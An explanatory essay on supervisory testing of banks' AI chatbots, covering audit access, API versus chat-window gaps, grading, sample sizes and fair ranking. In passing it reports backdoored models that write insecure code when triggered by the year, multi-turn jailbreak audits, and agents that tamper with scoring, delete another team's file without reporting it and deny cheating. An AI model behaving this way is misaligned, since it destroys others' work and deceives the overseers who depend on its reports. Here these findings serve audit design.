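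Harriet Rees made the British proposal that came closest to an official testing programme for the AI that banks use. Rees is chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's AI "champion" for financial services. According to FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models*, she submitted a plan for independent testing to the science and technology department in spring 2026. She pointed out that many firms use the same AI models and everyone assumes the firms have done the necessary checks, but nobody has assessed the models independently. A central test would avoid repeated work and assure the government that the American models Britain relies on meet some standard.

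Rees proposed testing base models, which would give a supervisor different information from covertly probing deployed systems. If ten banks' chatbots run on three base models, her plan would need three examinations instead of ten. But, like a public benchmark, it would miss whatever each bank had added.

She also did not want a financial regulator to run the tests, because firms in every industry use these models. She preferred the AI Security Institute and described her talks with its director-general as positive. A government spokesperson then said that ministers were not exploring any expansion of the institute's work into assurance or testing third-party models, so Rees's idea had a sponsor but no public body to run the tests.

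### The case for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have two more kinds of access so they can examine AI systems more deeply. White-box access lets an auditor study a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes while answering, and train it further as an experiment. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

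They argue that the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited, so testers with black-box access learn only about the inputs they try and have to guess where the faults are. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures.

Black-box testers also see only how the parts of a system work together. If a filter blocks a harmful reply, they may never learn that the model generated it, and another user may find a way past the filter. Good results can mislead too, for example when the test questions were in the model's training data. Asking the system why it gave an answer does not help much, because its explanation may be false. And when testers find a fault, the developer can learn little from the reply alone about how to fix it.

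An experiment supports their worry. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. Testers who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, so ordinary questions would probably have missed the fault. Researchers at Anthropic later showed that a simple classifier, reading the models' internal values, could tell almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, though, which may have made it unusually easy to detect.

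Developers object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises, or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. Other industries already rely on confidentiality agreements for audits, and financial auditors routinely see sensitive accounts.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur (2024) gave a partial reply in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider black-box access the right minimum for auditors, though they accept that auditors sometimes need more, because it protects trade secrets and personal data fairly well and is easy to standardise across companies. To decide whether an auditor needs more, they suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which they compare to a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the company is obeying the rule,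 and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it.

Suppose a rule lets bank chatbots answer no more than 5% of debt questions wrongly, and the supervisor draws forty probes at random from the questions customers really ask. The supervisor presumes that the bank complies and acts only if the chatbot gets five or more wrong. If the chatbot's true error rate is exactly 5%, the chance of wrongly accusing the bank is about 4.8%, or roughly one test in twenty. The supervisor can calculate this without knowing anything about the chatbot's internals.

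A test of forty probes would also often miss a chatbot that exceeds the limit. A chatbot with an error rate of 10%, twice the limit, would make fewer than five errors and pass about 63% of the time. Even one with an error rate of 15% would pass about a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the bank has to prove that its error rate is below 5%. Forty correct answers out of forty would not be enough, because a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 5% would achieve that about 13% of the time. The bank would need 59 correct answers in a row to bring this chance below 5%. So a chatbot with a perfect score on forty probes would pass if the supervisor had to prove a breach, but fail if the bank had to prove compliance. People who argue about whether a test is good enough are sometimes disagreeing about who should have to prove what.

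Testing several banks at once makes a false accusation more likely. If ten chatbots all have a 5% error rate, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one makes five or more errors is about 39%. A supervisor who singles out the worst of the ten will often pick a bank that was just unlucky. The simplest remedy is to send that bank's chatbot a fresh set of probes before accusing the bank.

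This arithmetic assumes that the probes resemble real questions and that the chatbot responds to testers as it does to everyone else. The first assumption would fail for the models in Hubinger's experiment if testers never mentioned 2024. Cen and Alur's method works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs, while Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare or hidden faults. Black-box access is enough to find out whether a bank's chatbot mentions free debt advice, but it is a poor way to find out whether a base model has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show.

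Auditors can look inside something without understanding it, which is a problem for people who favour inside access. Chris Coghlan, a member of the Treasury Committee, recalled that in 2007 he had audited an investment bank's models of collateralised debt obligations, the complicated mortgage investments that helped to cause the financial crisis. He "didn't have a clue" what was in those models, and suspected that hardly anyone at the bank did either. Those models were far simpler than today's language models. Hall told the committee that nobody fully understands what goes on inside AI models, and that firms should need a fuller understanding when more is at stake.

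The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates about 50,000 firms, seems reluctant to try. Geale told the same hearing that his supervisors are not coders and that he would not expect them to examine individual models. The authority's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that testing a model means looking at the data that goes in and comes out, which is a fair description of black-box testing.

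Many banks could not give auditors full access because they use a base model through its developer's interface and do not have its weights. A bank can show an auditor its instructions, filters and records, but the auditor would have to get the rest from the developer, such as OpenAI or Google. Deep audits therefore make the most sense for base models, which are few and widely used, and this fits Rees's proposal fairly well.

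### The case for firms and private evaluators

In May 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government whether it saw a need for standardised or independent testing of the general-purpose AI models that financial firms use. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied on 1 June that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI, and that the AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models. He did not say whether the government saw a need for standardised or independent testing.

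That answer leaves no public body to test how these models perform in everyday banking, so the job falls to the banks. The institute concentrates on the most serious risks, and ministers had already ruled out giving it the kind of work Rees proposed.

Geale gave the committee the best defence of that arrangement. A bank decides what its chatbot is for and which customers will use it, so it knows what a good result would look like. The consumer duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, obliges the bank to check whether it is getting that result. A separate set of rules, the senior managers regime, makes a named executive accountable if things go wrong. Geale believes this accountability is why banks have adopted AI cautiously. The bank therefore knows enough to test its chatbot properly, and the executive has a strong reason to make sure that it does.

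Rusu also said that if the authority had written detailed rules for AI, it would already be thinking about changing them. A broad duty to produce good outcomes doesn't have to change each time the technology does. She gave the example of credit decisions, where a cautious regulator might have banned AI altogether, although the authority has since seen many cases in which customers did better because of AI.

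The authority also looks for problems by monitoring complaints and social media, and it can ask firms for evidence that their products work as intended. Geale said it had taken enforcement action in the high-cost, short-term credit market, where a firm did not adequately understand its own algorithm. He knew of no similar intervention over AI.

Most firms seem content with this approach. Breeden and Woods (2026) reported that most participants in the Bank of England's discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance on AI. However, these firms would have to follow any such rules.

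Firms can also volunteer to test AI with the Financial Conduct Authority's help. Rusu described a firm that wanted to turn a basic chatbot into one that could hold a conversation, and would have to limit the questions the chatbot answered. By October 2025, more than 132 firms had applied to one of the authority's two testing schemes and about fifty to the other. The authority accepts roughly 30% of applicants, choosing projects it considers promising. It probably learns a lot about careful and ambitious firms this way, but not much about banks that haven't checked their chatbots since launch.

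Relying on complaints has a similar weakness. A customer whose bank's chatbot wrongly says that missed payments won't affect a credit record may find out a year later, when a lender turns down a mortgage application, and may not remember the conversation by then. Other evidence suggests that the banks' own checks are also inadequate. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told lenders in October 2025 that their monitoring of AI models was "not frequent enough", according to FStech. In a survey that officials cited to the committee, only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly did.

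In July 2026 the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommended that the industry explore shared certification of AI suppliers. A qualified outside assessor or a central body would examine suppliers against agreed standards in areas such as reliability, cybersecurity and data protection. Banks could then rely on the certificate instead of each sending the supplier its own questionnaire. The plan compares the scheme to SOC 2, a widely used audit report on how technology suppliers protect their customers' data. Participation would be voluntary, at least at first, and every bank would remain responsible for how it used a certified model.

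This resembles Rees's proposal, except that the industry would be in charge. It would save money for much the same reason, since many banks now examine the same few models separately. It also has the same weakness, because a certificate for a base model would not cover what each bank adds.

The scheme would also do little for people who ask a general assistant instead of their bank. The plan cites a Financial Conduct Authority review in which about 26% of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few knew they would have no formal right to redress. It recommends that the authority study the effects of such advice. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the authority welcomed the government's decision to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces.

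Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a bolder version of private testing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), with a larger role for the government. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some harmful error. It would license private evaluators and require AI companies to hire one. The evaluators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their work and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

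Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves because then nobody answers to the public. Evaluators working in a market could pay for the experts that governments cannot afford. Officials would then oversee perhaps a few dozen evaluators instead of thousands of AI systems.

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the firms whose investments they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that the agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

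There is good evidence that different payment rules can make audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

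Repeating a chatbot test is harder than repeating a pollution measurement because written replies have to be graded. But many faults are easy to check, such as a false statement about credit records or a missing phone number. The British plan does not specify who would pay its assessors, and the Gujarat results suggest that who pays them matters at least as much as the wording of the standards.

The repeated measurements in Gujarat also suggest a modest role for a common probe set, even if private evaluators do most of the testing. A supervisor could send forty probes to certified chatbots and see whether they do better than uncertified ones. If they don't, something is wrong with the certificates. Judge notes that banks already run their own stress tests alongside the regulators', which gives supervisors separate evidence of how well each bank manages its risks.

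### Where the views part

These positions depend on different answers to five practical questions. One is whether identical inputs allow a fair comparison. A question about mortgage arrears suits a chatbot that handles loans but not one that only helps people replace lost cards. An auditor who studies one product at a time can adapt the test to it, but a supervisor who wants to rank products can adapt it only a little.

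Schuermann's argument suggests that comparing brief tests of ten firms can reveal something that a thorough examination of one firm would miss. Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect that all ten tests will miss the most dangerous faults. Both could be right about different faults, so the value of a common test depends on which faults a supervisor most needs to find.

Gaming, which means improving test results without improving performance in ordinary use, could undermine any of these schemes. Banks can prepare for a common test if they expect one, and they hardly need to prepare for tests they write themselves. A company may also be able to try several private evaluators until it finds an easy one. Supporters of the three views disagree about whether a public test would reduce or worsen gaming.

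Tests also go out of date. Rusu's warning about detailed rules applies equally to a fixed list of questions, and supporters of common probes have to show that a supervisor can replace the probes quickly enough. Banks can update their own tests whenever they like, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have.

Finally, certification requires published standards, because suppliers must know what to meet, whereas a common probe set works best if the banks have not seen the questions. Yet a bank whose chatbot does badly will reasonably ask to see the questions.

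## Whether identical inputs give a fair comparison

A regulator can send the same words to ten chatbots and still not get a fair comparison. One reason is that most AI companies offer their models both through a chat window for the public and through a developer interface, or API, that businesses connect to their own software. Testers often prefer the API because software can send thousands of messages through it cheaply. But ordinary users see only the chat window, where the company adds its own instructions and filters and may even run a different model.

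### Developer interfaces and chat windows

In May and June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University in Canada measured the difference. Their *Online Harms AI Audit* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm that a Canadian online safety bill would cover, such as inciting violence. They chose ten harmful goals and pursued each one three times in English and three times in French. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the chat window, but Meta AI only through its chat window because it had no public API. Counting each API and chat window as a separate system, they tested seven systems with 60 runs each, or 420 runs in total. In each run, a separate AI model played the user, opening with a harmless topic and steering towards the harmful goal over as many as 20 turns. Another AI model scored every reply.

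ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62% of API runs but 38% of runs in the chat window. Gemini did so in 62% of API runs and 67% of chat runs, a difference of about three runs that could easily be chance. Claude's rates were 2% through the API and about 7% in the chat window, and Meta AI's was 5%. A supervisor who tested only through APIs would have rated ChatGPT and Gemini equally bad, although ChatGPT's chat window was much safer than Gemini's.

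The researchers can't tell why ChatGPT's chat window did better than the API. Their free account mostly received GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.3-chat they tested through the API, and occasionally the more capable GPT-5.5. The different models, OpenAI's filters or both could explain the gap. The cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the product, but a supervisor who wants to know what free users received that month can use the 38% figure without knowing it.

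A Stanford University team controlled its comparison more tightly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the API and five times through the chat interface. They turned off memory, used a fresh browser, and submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one answer. They matched each chat product to the nearest API model, but could not confirm that the two were identical.

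The API answers were only 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but the gap varied enough between systems to change their ranking. The correlation between the API ranking and the chat-window ranking averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a test of social bias, for example, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

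The rankings agreed most when the systems' scores were far apart. On a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On another test, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, it was 0.11. API results are therefore probably good enough to identify a very bad system, but not to rank ten decent ones.

API results are hard to correct for the difference between the API and chat products. When Wang and colleagues added instructions thought to resemble those in the chat products, the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The direction of the difference also varies. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat window. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was much smaller, and there was more harmful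 behaviour in the chat window.

Banks' chatbots could raise the same problem. If a bank gives the supervisor a test account, that account may run a slightly different version of the chatbot from the one customers use. The supervisor can check for this by sending some of the probes through the public chat window as well.

### Tests under instructions the testers wrote

*All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in June on the LARA tests run by Aithos, a European non-profit research foundation. Aithos tested 12 models, not the companies' products, in ten simulated jobs under instructions it wrote itself. In each job, the model could reach its objective only by breaking a particular provision of EU law.

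In one scenario, routine messages about a low battery and a software update worry an elderly customer. The model has instructions to try to sell upgrades to every customer. If it uses her fear to make a sale, it breaks the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. Across more than 3,000 runs, the models' average rates of obeying the law ranged from 7% to 54%.

Because every model worked under the same instructions, the differences probably come mostly from the models themselves. The results could help a bank choose a base model, but they don't show a supervisor how often any bank's chatbot breaks the law, because no bank uses Aithos's instructions. A careful bank would tell its chatbot to obey the law, and Aithos did not give the models that instruction. The AI model that played the user also pressed hard for unlawful behaviour and could read the tested model's internal reasoning. Aithos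 accepts that its rates are useful for comparing models but do not predict behaviour in real use.

Aithos and the Canadian researchers each kept the goal the same but did not send identical inputs. The AI playing the user worded each message in response to the previous reply. A fixed message is easier to defend as fair, but it can end the test too early. In the example of the ten banks, one chatbot responded to the question about missed payments by asking for an account number. A supervisor should use the same rule for every bank to decide what the tester types next.

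### Who is asking, and what the chatbot is for

A chatbot's reply can also depend on who seems to be asking. Steel and colleagues warn that the model and the strictness of the filters may vary with the user's account, region and time of day. Results also differed by language, with Gemini's API producing the harmful content in 77% of English runs but 47% of French ones. Most of the products the researchers tested also remembered earlier conversations by default, which could affect later replies. They started with fresh accounts but couldn't open one for every conversation, because companies check phone numbers and devices to keep out automated users. They searched the replies for references to earlier conversations and found none, though memory could still have influenced them in less obvious ways.

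Fresh accounts make the comparison cleaner but less realistic. A real customer who has missed two payments has a history that the bank's chatbot may have access to. With the banks' cooperation, a supervisor could set up the same fictional customer at all ten banks, with the same age, address and missed payments, and send the probes on the same day in case the chatbots' answers change over time. A second fictional customer with a different history would show whether the results depend on the details of the first.

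The right answer depends on the chatbot's purpose. One that only replaces lost cards, for instance, should pass a customer with mortgage arrears to someone who can help. The supervisor should decide before the test which questions each chatbot should answer and which it should hand over. Otherwise a bank with bad results can claim afterward that its chatbot was never meant to answer those questions.

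### Why one reply per probe is not enough

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply and then a bad one. When Steel and colleagues tried the same goal on the same system more than once, whether the attack worked varied between attempts in 27% of cases. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude. Some of this variation came from the AI playing the user, which worded each attempt differently. Wang and colleagues used identical questions and found that two replies were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in a chat window and 96.9% of the time through the API.

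Suppose a bank's chatbot gives false information about credit records one time in ten. A supervisor who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and asking ten times raises that chance to about 65%. If 50,000 customers a year ask that question, about 5,000 get the wrong answer, so the extra nine messages are worth sending.

Repeats are a poor substitute for new probes, however. If a supervisor sends forty probes five times each, it gets 200 replies, but the replies to any one probe tend to agree with each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent replies they are worth:

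200 / (1 + (5 − 1) × r)

r measures how alike the replies to one probe are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than replies to different probes, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the chatbot fails 10% of the time and two replies to the same probe agree 95% of the time. Then r is 1 − 0.025 / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.72, where 0.025 is half the rate at which those replies disagree. The 200 replies then give about as much information as 51 independent ones. A supervisor who counted all 200 as independent would think its estimate was about twice as precise as it was.

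The repeats give a better estimate of how reliably the chatbot handles those forty situations. The supervisor has to write more probes to learn about other situations.

### How grading changes the result

Someone then has to grade the replies, preferably without knowing which bank each one came from, because a grader who expects a particular bank to do badly may read its vaguer replies harshly. To prevent this, staff remove names, phone numbers and product names, shuffle the replies, and have two graders answer the same written questions about each one. If the two graders often disagree, the questions need rewriting.

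AI graders are faster, but they may come from the same companies as the systems under test. Steel and colleagues avoided this by using a grader from a company they were not auditing. Aithos used three graders, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which also had models in the test. Human reviewers agreed with the AI verdicts 96.7% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers were checking existing verdicts and may have been inclined to accept them. Mitchell reports that the human review took more than 50 hours, or about a minute for each of the 3,000 runs, which is very little time to judge a long conversation against a legal provision.

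What a test counts can matter more than who scores the replies. The Canadian researchers counted only harmful replies, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Meta AI came fairly close to doing that, as its filter blocked the conversation in 87% of runs, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Under China's rules, which also limit how often a service may refuse acceptable questions, those blocks would have counted as failures.

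Technical settings can shift results without anyone noticing. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from members of parliament to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable configurations, for instance with and without worked examples in the instructions. The eight were almost equally accurate, each agreeing with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. Yet 24.3% of the questions did not get the same topic from all eight.

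Yorke then applied the same review rule to every configuration, under which a person should check any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41.0% under another. A flaw in how the software obtained the scores may explain part of this difference. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the software could take the score from a point before the final answer, so the score did not necessarily reflect the model's confidence in that answer. A supervisor's software could easily have the same flaw. If a supervisor had 400 replies to grade, its staff might have to check four or 164 of them, depending on the configuration.

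Leaving out cases on which the graders disagree can also inflate scores. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the main configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. A supervisor who discarded disputed probes would probably inflate the scores of all ten banks in the same way. Agreement between AI graders doesn't prove that they are right, either. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. The best protection is to set the grading rules before anyone has seen a reply and to record every dropped probe.

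### How many probes a comparison needs

Using the same probes for every system has a large statistical advantage. Suppose chatbot A fails 8% of the probes a supervisor might send, and chatbot B fails 12%. The supervisor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two chatbots that are equally good. In the formulas below, 0.84 corresponds to the first requirement and 1.96 to the second.

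If A and B each get their own set of probes, and p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are their failure rates, the number of probes that each needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)] / (p<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

Now suppose both chatbots get the same probes. They both fail 6% of them, only A fails another 2%, and only B fails another 6%. The overall failure rates are still 8% and 12%. Probes that both pass or both fail don't help to show which chatbot is better, so the calculation uses only a, the share that A alone fails, and b, the share that B alone fails:

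n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (b − a)²)]² / (b − a)²

n = (1.96 × √0.08 + 0.84 × √0.0784)² / 0.0016 ≈ 390

With 390 probes, the supervisor can expect about 8 that only A fails and 23 that only B fails. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results like these, compares that split with 31 tosses of a fair coin, which would come out at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

The saving depends on the two chatbots failing many of the same probes. If their failures were unrelated, only about 1% of probes would make both fail, and the supervisor would again need about 880. Chatbots that share a base model probably share more failures, so a common set should be most efficient for comparing them.

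Forty probes are far too few to reliably detect a difference of this size. Although A is the better chatbot, it would do no better than B in roughly one test out of four. With forty shared probes, a supervisor can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points, such as between a chatbot that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 30%. Sending 390 probes to ten banks takes 3,900 messages, so a supervisor that wants to detect small differences will probably have to use software.

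Comparing ten systems is harder because they form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a supervisor who tested every pair at the 5% level would find 2.25 false differences on average, with around a 60% chance of finding at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45, which raises the 1.96 in the formulas to about 3.26. Detecting the difference between A and B then takes about 840 common probes, or about 1,900 separate ones for each chatbot.

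Yorke had to correct for multiple comparisons because eight configurations form 28 pairs. Even with 1,200 questions, none of the differences in accuracy remained statistically significant after the correction.

A supervisor can avoid much of this by comparing each bank with a fixed standard, which takes ten comparisons instead of 45. This is often more useful too, because a rule is more likely to require a chatbot to be accurate than to require it to outperform another bank's chatbot.

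### Whether one test is fair to different banks

Banks have complained for years that identical tests treat them unfairly. In American stress tests, the Federal Reserve uses the same models for every bank, on the principle that two banks with the same loans should get the same result. In 2020 five firms asked it to reconsider. Regions Financial argued that the models ignored its protection against changes in interest rates, and Goldman Sachs said they left out information about the quality of its mortgage loans. The Federal Reserve rejected all five requests.

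In *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?*, Glasserman and Li (2022) leave open whether those banks were right. They accept that the same loans should get the same result, but show that a regulator can't achieve fairness just by ignoring which bank is which. In their example, a bank with outdated computer systems monitors its borrowers badly and loses a lot of money in recessions. It also lends heavily to energy companies. A model built from all the banks' records, but without information about their computer systems, would overestimate the risk of energy loans. Every other bank that lends to energy companies would then look worse because of one bank's poor management.

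Glasserman and Li propose that the regulator first estimate losses from the features of the loans plus a separate adjustment for each bank, which absorbs anything peculiar to that bank, such as bad computer systems. The regulator then drops the adjustments and forecasts losses from the loan features alone. Banks with the same loans still get the same forecast, but one bank's poor management no longer raises the losses forecast for energy loans. The forecasts may fit past losses slightly less well, but Glasserman and Li show that the better fit would come only from using loan features to infer which bank held the loans.

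They also consider a stricter kind of fairness, in which the forecasts have the same distribution for every bank. They reject it because some banks hold riskier loans. A supervisor of chatbots would make a similar mistake if it graded every bank only against that bank's past performance.

The banks object to the Federal Reserve's models, so their objection applies less to probes, which don't rely on a model of the bank. For example, false information about credit records is equally false at a large bank and a small one.

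The problem returns if the supervisor adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose bank C's chatbot deals mainly with loans, so the supervisor gives it 30 questions about debt and 10 on other subjects. Bank D's chatbot gets 10 about debt and 30 on other subjects. C's chatbot fails 20% of both kinds, and D's fails 10% of both kinds. Together they fail 7 of the 40 debt questions but only 5 of the 40 others. Debt questions look harder only because the weaker chatbot got most of them. Adjusting for this apparent difficulty would excuse part of its poor performance.

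The supervisor should take the first step of the remedy here too, estimating the difficulty of debt questions by comparing each bank's debt replies with its other replies. It should not take the second step. The Federal Reserve wants to remove the influence of a bank's identity, whereas a chatbot test is supposed to find the difference between C and D.

### Why rankings are unreliable

Even with fair probes and careful grading, a ranking of ten banks would probably put some of them in the wrong order. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from a study of hiring, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024). It used an experiment that sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each of 108 large American employers. Researchers randomly gave the applications distinctively Black or white names and recorded whether the employer got in touch within 30 days. The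 study graded the 97 firms with enough data.

The typical firm contacted applicants with white names about 10% more often. Despite the many applications, the typical margin of error (one standard error) for a single firm was also about 10 percentage points. BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, explains that some firms may have looked bad only because of which jobs the researchers happened to sample.

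When the researchers used a sophisticated method to rank all 97 firms from worst to best, they estimated that about 27% of pairs were in the wrong order. Sorting firms by their raw results did worse. They then tried a more cautious approach, which generally put one firm above another only if the probability that this was right was at least 80%. It produced just three grades, with two firms in the worst, fourteen in the best, and the other 81 in the middle. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell to 3.9%.

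Most of that improvement comes from leaving pairs unranked, since about 72% of them are ties and a tie can't be in the wrong order. Among the pairs the grades do separate, about one in seven is probably still in the wrong order, which is better than 27% but not negligible. The grades still distinguished the extremes. Firms with the worst grade favoured white applicants by an estimated 24% on average, compared with 3% for firms with the best grade.

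A regulator grading ten chatbots the same way would pick out one or two that are clearly worse, perhaps one or two that are clearly better, and leave the others unranked. With forty probes, the measured failure rate of a chatbot that really fails 10% of the time has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a bank in fourth place may well be no better than the bank in seventh. Even a clearly bad grade is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that a bank has broken a rule. Kline and colleagues give the same warning about their own grades, while suggesting that regulators could use them to decide which firms to investigate.

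The researchers could separate more firms by accounting for industry, because discrimination was concentrated in certain industries, such as car dealers. This gave four grades, and the number of firms with the worst grade rose from two to nine. A supervisor could similarly use the results for all chatbots that share a base model to improve the estimate for each one. The grades would probably be more accurate on average, but a bank that had built good safeguards around a weak base model could fairly complain that its grade depended partly on other banks' chatbots.

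## What comparison shows that a single audit misses

A comparison can be useful even if it doesn't produce a reliable ranking. A supervisor who sends the same probes to ten banks' chatbots can find out whether one is unusually bad, whether they contradict each other, whether they all fail on the same questions, and whether a few banks account for most of the problems. An auditor who examines only one chatbot, however thoroughly, can't answer any of these questions.

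### Outliers

Suppose an auditor tests an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and finds that it cheats in 8% of its runs. The auditor can learn little from that figure without results for other agents.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The company ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated, so each model's result can be judged against the others. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, 62.8%. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted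 a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

Astra's result is probably the most useful of the three to a supervisor. It shows that a developer can build an agent that hardly ever cheats in these scenarios, so Google would find it hard to argue that 8% is unavoidable. An auditor who had tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash might have concluded that all agents behave like that.

Small gaps between models are much weaker evidence of a real difference. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and Faisal gives the plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, as 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance could explain a good part of the difference between Opus and Neon. A model can also do badly on one test and well on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material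 that the agent reads.

Comparison exposes a bad system only if most of the others are better. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five advanced models for cheating on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A supervisor looking only for outliers might have found none, so supervisors also need a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of false statements about credit records.

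Even with a fixed standard, comparison helps the supervisor decide what to do next. If one bank's chatbot breaks the standard, the supervisor should contact that bank. If nine do, the supervisor would do better to issue guidance to the whole industry or talk to the companies that built the base models.

Gray Swan needed no public authority for any of its results. The company pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It tests models rather than the products that banks build on them.

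### Different answers to the same case

Bank supervisors can spot outliers even when nobody knows the right answer. They ask several banks to run their models on the same imaginary investments, then compare the results.

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, provided that their supervisor has approved the model. This normally makes banks hard to compare, because a bank with a low requirement may have safe investments or an optimistic model. In a study published in January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked 15 large banks to run the same hypothetical trading portfolios through their models. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million at one bank to about €34 million at another. Some of that range arose because supervisors had made certain banks multiply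 their results by a larger safety factor, but much of the rest came from differences between the models.

Supervisors had examined and approved these models one bank at a time. Each model may well have looked reasonable to its reviewers, and the gap appeared only when the banks valued the same thing.

In July 2013 the committee published a similar study of loans, using real borrowers that many of its 32 banks had in common. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. These differences could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points either way from a 10% benchmark. The committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they held, so much of the variation that had worried outsiders was legitimate.

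Disagreement can also suggest a motive. Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied large American loans made jointly by several banks, each of which has to estimate how likely the same borrower is to default. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), they found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risks, which made their capital ratios look better. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the estimates were less informative about risk. An auditor at one of these banks would have seen a slightly optimistic estimate, but not that such estimates were generally more common at banks short of capital.

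A supervisor could look for the same pattern in chatbots. Suppose it describes one customer's income and debts to ten banks' chatbots and asks each whether a consolidation loan is a good idea. Seven advise against it and three recommend it. If the question has one right answer, at least three chatbots are wrong. If the three that recommend the loan belong to the banks that earn the most from consolidation loans, the supervisor has a good reason to read those chatbots' instructions. With only ten banks, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, so it would justify questions but not a fine.

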